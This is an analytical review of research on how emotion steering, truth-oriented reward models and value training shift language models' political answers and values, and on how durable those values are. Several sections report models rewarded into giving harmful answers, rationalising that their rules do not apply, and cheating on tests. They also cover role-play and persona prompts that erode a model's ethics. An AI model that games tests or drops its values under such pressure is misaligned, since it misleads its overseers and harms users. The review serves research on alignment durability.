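Steering a model along a direction with no political content can still change its political answers. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models along directions for emotions and gave them the Wahl-O-Mat in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. The Wahl-O-Mat is a public questionnaire that compares a German voter's answers with the parties' official positions, and it has new statements before each major election (*Large Means Left*, 2025).

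Steering Mistral 7B toward positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left, and steering it toward negative emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of the parties by agreement with the model stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. The ranking combines many answers, so several can flip without changing the order. A researcher who recorded only the closest party would therefore have found no side effect.

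Other models left little to measure because Qwen 2.5 7B was locked into its answer on 89% of the statements and Gemma 2 9B on 95%. Hollbeck and colleagues also steered Mistral between duty-based and outcome-based moral reasoning. This changed its moral reasoning as intended but didn't affect its results on either political test, so not every evaluative direction affects political answers.

The shift in Mistral might also be acquiescence, if positive emotions make the model more likely to agree and the left supports more of the statements as worded than the right does. Giving the model opposing versions of each statement, as in Ko's test, would show whether this is the case.

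### Why training for truth can produce a left lean

Steering lasts only while researchers apply it. Training on facts can also have political side effects, which Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. A reward model scores text, and developers use these scores to train chat models toward preferred answers.

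Fulay and colleagues first tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements matched by topic. All three scored the left-leaning side higher. But developers had trained these models on human preferences, which mix helpfulness, harmlessness and truth. To isolate truth, the researchers trained Pythia reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, covering common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, science and everyday knowledge. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the reward model scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

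The lean varied greatly by topic. Adding the baseline in their regression to the coefficient for each topic gives the reward for a right-leaning statement minus that for a left-leaning one:

| Topic | Right minus left |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
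| Death penalty | +0.15 |

Biased training data is the simplest explanation, and Fulay and colleagues tested for it in two ways. First, they looked for political content and found it in about 2% of the examples on misconceptions and less than 1% elsewhere. They removed this content, and the models still leaned left. Second, they trained a simple model on three-word sequences, in case false statements and right-leaning ones use similar wording. It reproduced the lean only for the everyday facts, which GPT-4 and Gemini had written. But three-word sequences can't capture everything about style, and another language model wrote the political statements. If its left-leaning statements were more fluent, a reward model might score them higher for their prose. Pairs of statements written by partisans of each side would test this.

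*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) cites the result to support a different explanation, that facts and party positions really overlap. An honest model has to accept the evidence on climate change and vaccines, which the far right more often rejects. A harmless model has to put care and fairness first, which Hagendorff regards as left-wing values, while developers don't instruct models to honour authority or tradition. On this view, a left lean is a consequence of alignment rather than a defect.

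Hagendorff offers an argument but no new experiment, and the way the lean varies by topic fits that argument poorly. If the truth favoured the left, the lean should be strongest on topics where the parties disagree about evidence. But it was over three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, and it reversed on the death penalty. Overlap between the truth and left-wing positions might explain part of the lean on climate, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

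The remaining possible explanation is an association learned in pretraining. If careful, factual writing on the web also tends to favour unions, a model that learns to reward such writing may also reward support for unions. Experiments by Hahm and colleagues make this plausible, since documents that merely described two traits together were enough to make training on one trait bring out the other. When one set of documents paired traits A and B and another paired B and C, training on A alone also produced C in 64% to 100% of replies.

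In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B's representations of uncontroversial statements, then applied them to disputed political claims. With no persona, the probes classified most claims that liberals endorse as true. When the prompt told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the median probability of "true" for those claims fell well below 50% on all three kinds of probe. The claims were the same, so at least part of the link between truth and liberal claims depends on whose perspective the model adopts.

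Some of the link remained when the persona changed. Even with a conservative persona, the model rarely denied climate change, and the probes still rated many conservative claims as untrue. The probes also may not measure truth alone. Without a persona, the model would be expected to assert true statements, so the probes may track expected assertions, like the probe in Jayabahu's experiment with allies and rivals.

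Association seems the best explanation for most of the lean, with some real overlap on questions of science. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by further training a base model on text in which accurate writers hold conservative views, then repeating the truthfulness training. If association caused the lean, the lean should shrink or reverse.

### Training one value and measuring others

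Fulay and colleagues studied one kind of side effect from one kind of training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied the side effects of training on many different values. They drew 66 values from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models and trained a separate version of a model on each of 49 of them. They repeated this with two training methods and four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

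To measure the results, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let *a* be a model's average score for acting on some value before training on another value, and *a*′ the score afterward. The generalization score is

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rises, and
*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls.

If training on kindness raises a model's score for honesty from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the remaining gap to 1, and *G* is 0.5. If the score falls to 0.45, it loses a quarter of its starting value, and *G* is −0.25. The results form a matrix with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 measured ones.

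Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the matrix before training. They represented each value by the difference between the model's mean hidden states for responses that support it and for responses that oppose it. The more similar two values were by this measure, the more training on one tended to promote the other, though the rank correlation was only moderate, at about 0.45. Similarity between written descriptions of the values was almost useless for predicting these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05.

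Similarity did better here than in the steering experiments of Ong and colleagues, perhaps because training effects are more symmetrical. Liu and colleagues estimate that a perfect symmetric measure could reach 0.89. This figure somewhat overstates the symmetry, because they compared each matrix with an average that includes the matrix itself. Even a matrix with no symmetry would score about 0.7 by this method.

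Liu and colleagues also used a longer list of 266 values that other researchers had collected from Claude's conversations with users. Without training models on these values, they sorted them by hidden-state similarity into four groups, which they call attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. When they applied the grouping to the 49 trained values, it matched the observed side effects better than two existing classifications did.

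Developers train models on many values together, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They defined a set's coherence as the average cosine similarity between its values. Then they inserted a response that violated the trained values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to those values. Models trained on more coherent sets tended to recover better, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Coherence computed from written descriptions of the values had no reliable relationship with recovery (0.12).

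Similar values may reinforce one another during training, so that six of them work almost like one value with six times the examples. Alternatively, the coherent sets may have contained more of the values that resist pressure anyway. Comparing the same value's resistance to pressure in a coherent set and a mixed one would distinguish these explanations.

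## How well trained values withstand further training and prompting

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model returns to its trained values after one response that violates them. Values can also come under pressure from later training, from users and from people who edit the model, so "durability" has several meanings. Suppose developers have trained a model to stay neutral on the minimum wage. Researchers could test the durability of that neutrality in at least four ways:

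- Remove a direction from the model's hidden states.
- Fine-tune the model on something else, such as cooking questions.
- Use reinforcement learning to reward it for taking sides.
- Tell it in the prompt to answer as a campaigner.

A value that withstands ablation may not withstand fine-tuning or prompting, so an ablation study can't predict by itself how long the value will last. Ablation removes one component and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, so it can gradually remove a value that is too widely spread for any single ablation to remove. It might also leave intact a value concentrated in a few components if the new examples don't train the model to change it. Prompting changes no weights, yet Ko's four-sentence system prompt moved a model's answers on Taiwan much further than steering did.

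### Compassion for animals after unrelated fine-tuning

Further training on an unrelated subject is the mildest of these tests, and every commercial model goes through something like it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose compassion for animals because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of new training easier to isolate. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports that link concern for animals with good outcomes and with being a helpful AI assistant. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

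An AI judge scored both models on 26 questions about the treatment of animals, some of them about invented species. The researchers then gave both models ordinary instruction training that had nothing to do with animals:

| Unrelated samples | Model trained on documents | Model trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

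The advantage of the documents shrank from 36 points to 6, and then to a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brazilek and Tidmarsh still list survival through conventional fine-tuning among their contributions, but these results contradict that claim.

The last row doesn't show how much compassion remained, because general practice at answering may also raise the score. Careful reasoning earns points on these questions, and both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 samples even though the extra training never mentioned animals. Testing a third copy trained only on the 5,000 unrelated samples would help separate the two effects. If it also scored about 52%, little of either kind of compassion training would remain, whereas a much lower score would mean that both kinds still had some effect.

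The documents also contained 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the answers, so the gap between 77% and 40% can't show that documents teach values better than examples do. The later loss of the value is more striking because it happened despite that much training material.

Some effects lasted longer. In a separate experiment, training on the animal documents also made a model more compassionate toward people, whom the documents never mentioned, than training on documents about urban density did. The difference remained significant after instruction training. The order of training may matter too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues found lasting effects when they added documents to a base model, before it learned to follow instructions. The animal documents were instead added to a finished chat model.

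A lower score also doesn't prove that the model lost what it had learned. The unrelated training may have stopped the association from affecting the model's answers without erasing it, as Tam proposes for partisan content. Researchers could test this by retraining the model on a few of the original documents. If its score recovered much faster than that of a model that had never seen those documents, part of the association must have survived.

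### Beneficial traits under harmful prompts and training

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports more hostile tests, which OpenAI researchers ran on one of the company's own models. They replaced 5% of the data in the model's reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data.

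The model with the new traits did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that its training hadn't covered. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, so the gains depended more on what was rewarded than on what the conversations were about.

To test resistance to prompts, the researchers told both models to adopt a persona and averaged their scores on five health and mental-health evaluations, where higher is better:

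| Persona in the prompt | Baseline | Trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives poor medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives disallowed mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The poor-advice persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 but lowered the score of the model with beneficial traits by only 0.119. The careful persona raised both scores by about 0.09, so the model with beneficial traits still responded to personas. Refusals may explain part of its resistance to the harmful one, since a model that declines to answer can't give dangerous advice. Across the alignment evaluations, it refused 23.9% of the time and the baseline 13.2%. With ordinary prompts, it still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations when only questions that both models answered were counted. The same comparison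 on the persona prompts would show how much of the resistance came from refusing.

The researchers also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. On two health evaluations, the model with beneficial traits lost 0.26 points on average, not much less than the 0.33 lost by a comparison model. On three broader evaluations of alignment, it lost 0.10 and the comparison model lost 0.36. The trained behaviour weakened where the new training directly opposed it, but the harm spread less to other subjects than it did in the comparison model.

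However, the comparison model in this test had not yet undergone the reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of such training might make a model's behaviour harder to change. Fine-tuning the original baseline on the same bad advice would separate the effect of the beneficial traits from the effect of more training.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

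Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught models a set of values, then used reinforcement learning to reward the exact opposite. They first used character training to teach the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS to follow a written constitution. Its five rules were to avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, and favour America. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so they were easy to track. By the end of character training, the models almost always chose the preferred cheese and the American company.

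In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain language. After 60 training steps, the original GPT-OSS gave harmful answers to 82% of new maths-style requests, up from 8%. The character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% at that point, but by 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original's. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on other prompts held the rate to 65%, still far above its starting level.

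The rule against harm may have contributed little even to the delay, because a model whose constitution left out that rule learned to give harmful answers about as slowly. Character training may simply have moved the model further from the behaviour the new reward favoured.

The models could still cite their rules after they stopped following them. In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, such as that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original GPT-OSS after the same training. Reminding the models of the constitution didn't bring harmful answers back near their earlier level. A probe might well detect the rule in such a model, so researchers who relied on one could conclude that the value had survived even though it no longer controlled the answers.

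In the other experiment, the reward came from programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The researchers then gave the models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. On one set, the original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Character-trained models also learned to cheat, at rates of 52% under a constitution that simply assigned the rules and 13% under one that justified them by America's interests. Khursheed and colleagues found that the difference between those two rates didn't exceed the variation between repeated runs.

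On a different set of mostly written tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training. Like the beneficial traits, the rule held up better in situations that differed from those where training had rewarded breaking it. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have reported that trained values persist because the later training in those studies didn't reward acting against them.

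The preference for America, the closest thing in the study to a political stance, doesn't fit that explanation because it often weakened even when no reward opposed it. In control runs without the rewarded harmful requests, models ended up choosing the American option 19% to 89% of the time, but the listed cheese at least 90% of the time. After ordinary training on fixing software bugs, two models chose the American option 60% and 77% of the time.

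The controls also suggest that the model learned its preferences for America and for the listed cheeses separately, even from a constitution that connected them. That constitution derived the cheese rule from loyalty to America, on the grounds that buying American cheese supports American producers. If the model had learned this connection, its preference for the cheeses should have weakened along with its loyalty. In the control runs that rewarded following the constitution, the preference for America fell to between 19% and 52%, including in models trained on this constitution, but those models' preference for the listed cheeses stayed above 90%.

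The cheese preference may have lasted better than the one about America because the cheese rule names 12 cheeses, which a model can memorise, whereas the rule about America has to cover companies it doesn't name. Another possible explanation is that GPT-OSS had learned to stay neutral between countries before character training, and further training revived that habit. Researchers could test this by replacing the general rule about America with a list of named companies. If that preference lasted as well as the one for cheese, the first explanation would be the better one.

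These results come from one model, with one round of character training for each constitution. The training changed only a small set of added weights, and training all of the model's weights might produce values that are harder or easier to remove.

### Moral training and one added direction

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) looked for the trained value inside the model, Gemma 2 27B, which none of the studies above did. The model played a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, and an AI judge rewarded good moral reasoning. In a quarter of the games, the model was also prompted to adopt a persona that rejected ordinary ethics.

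Singh then gave the model 205 moral scenarios, such as whether to sell medicine to a poor family or to a rich customer. Each choice had a score for harm, deception and similar faults, with lower scores being more ethical. Five prompts designed to make the model drop its ethics raised the untrained model's score by 0.175 on average, but the trained model's by only 0.030. The score of a model trained with the same personas but random rewards rose by 0.168, so exposure to the personas wasn't enough to produce the resistance.

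The training that produced this resistance also lowered accuracy on the ETHICS test of moral judgment from 78% to 68%. The resistance was less clear in smaller models. An earlier version of the training, without the personas, protected Gemma 2 9B against four of the five prompts but not against role-play. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were too noisy to interpret.

To find out whether a single direction could reproduce the effect, Singh averaged the trained model's hidden states at layer 21 of 46 on the prompts with pressure and subtracted the untrained model's average. Adding this difference to the untrained model at a high strength reduced the effect of pressure from 0.173 to 0.054. Since training reduced it to 0.030, the direction recovered

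(0.173 − 0.054) / (0.173 − 0.030) = 83%

of the benefit. Singh reports one major exception. When the prompt told the model to play Lord Varys, the schemer from *Game of Thrones*, the direction recovered only 29%.

But the 29% is the amount by which the direction lowered the model's score, not the share of training's benefit that it recovered. The published scores for four of the five prompts allow a like-for-like comparison:

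| Pressure in the prompt | Untrained | Direction added | Trained | Share of training's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles cause suffering | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.051 | 64% |
| Ethical reasoning is switched off | 0.257 | 0.072 | 0.054 | 91% |
| The immoral choice is the moral one | 0.154 | 0.076 | 0.052 | 76% |
| Play Lord Varys | 0.280 | 0.198 | 0.167 | 73% |

Moral training works least well against role-play. By this measure, the direction reproduces about the same share of training's success under role-play as it does under other kinds of pressure.

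Singh argues that named characters are hard to resist because they give the model a strong identity to adopt. The trained model scored 0.167 as Varys and 0.151 as Cersei Lannister, but only 0.048 as an unnamed fictional character. However, the unnamed character had appeared in training and the named ones hadn't, so familiarity could also explain the difference. Training another copy on named characters and testing it on new ones would help separate the two explanations.

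The 83% may also be somewhat too high, because Singh computed the direction from the same 1,025 prompts used to test it and chose the strength that worked best on them. Interventions at four other layers helped little or not at all, which suggests that the effect is specific to layer 21. The effect still needs to be confirmed on new scenarios and new kinds of pressure.

### Could the same direction remove the value?

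Singh added the direction to the untrained model but never removed it from the trained one. The experiment therefore shows that the direction is largely sufficient for resistance to pressure, but it doesn't show whether the trained model needs it.

Training may also have built a second mechanism for the same behaviour, and Singh's measurements are consistent with this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the hidden states of the morally trained and untrained models was 0.82, compared with 0.98 after training on random rewards. Moral training therefore changed the model much more than random rewards did. Some of those changes may be unrelated to resisting pressure, but others could support it independently of the direction at layer 21.

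A fair removal test would set the trained model's score along the direction to the untrained model's average rather than to zero, to undo only what training had added. If the trained model then changed its answers under pressure as often as the untrained one, its resistance would depend on the direction. If it still resisted, training must have created another mechanism for resisting pressure.

Singh switched off attention heads in the trained model one at a time. Under the Varys prompt, this made the choices less ethical for 25 of 160 heads and more ethical for 38 others. Singh interprets this as competition between heads that support moral behaviour and heads that promote compliance with the role. The test used only 30 scenarios and counted any change above 0.02, so some heads may have qualified by chance. Repeating it on new scenarios would show which effects are stable. No single head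 changed the score by more than 0.07, so none of the tested heads was solely responsible for the resistance.

Adding a single direction to a model's activations caused it to refuse requests, and removing that direction suppressed refusal. However, removing Tam's partisan direction still left partisan answers on some issues. A direction that produces a value when added may therefore not eliminate it when removed, particularly when training has changed many layers.

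### Are some values locked in by pretraining?

If later training can weaken the values developers add, values from pretraining might last longer because far more text supports them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, describe some values as "pre-train locked", meaning that only continued pretraining could change them. They tested prompting, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning, and sorted Schwartz's ten values by the least intensive method that shifted each one far enough. A value counted as locked if none of these methods worked.

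The paper applies this method to Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, which gives 20 combinations of model and value. A prompt was enough to correct the value in 12 of them, and only one, tradition in Qwen, counted as locked. One case is very little evidence for a general class of locked values, and the 12 prompt results fit poorly with the paper's broader claim that models' values resist correction by prompts.

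The label "locked" is doubtful even in that one case. Supervised fine-tuning shifted Qwen's score for tradition by 0.227. In a second test on different data, Zhang and colleagues counted a smaller shift, 0.215 in Qwen's score for conformity, as large enough to be a change. By that standard, fine-tuning had already changed the value for tradition.

The second test doesn't independently confirm the label either. It left out supervised fine-tuning, which had shifted tradition most, and its figures for preference training are identical to those in the first test. The labeling method also predicted poorly in the middle of the scale. Of the seven cases it assigned to reasoning or fine-tuning, the second test confirmed only one.

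Continued pretraining is still a proposal. The results for these two models cover prompts, reasoning and fine-tuning, and none shows a tradition score changing after continued pretraining. One failed fine-tuning run would not show that fine-tuning can't work, since more or better examples might succeed.

In other experiments, training on documents did shift values. Waight and colleagues made a model more favourable to China's government by continuing its pretraining on state media, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh increased compassion for animals by training on synthetic documents. But the animal study also found that a value learned from documents can fade after further training on a few thousand unrelated examples.

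If pretrained values are durable, the cause could be the amount of text, its variety, or its place at the start of training. Researchers could separate these causes by teaching the same value with equal numbers of tokens in documents and in conversations, before instruction training in some models and after it in others. They would then fine-tune every model in the same way and compare how much of the value remained.
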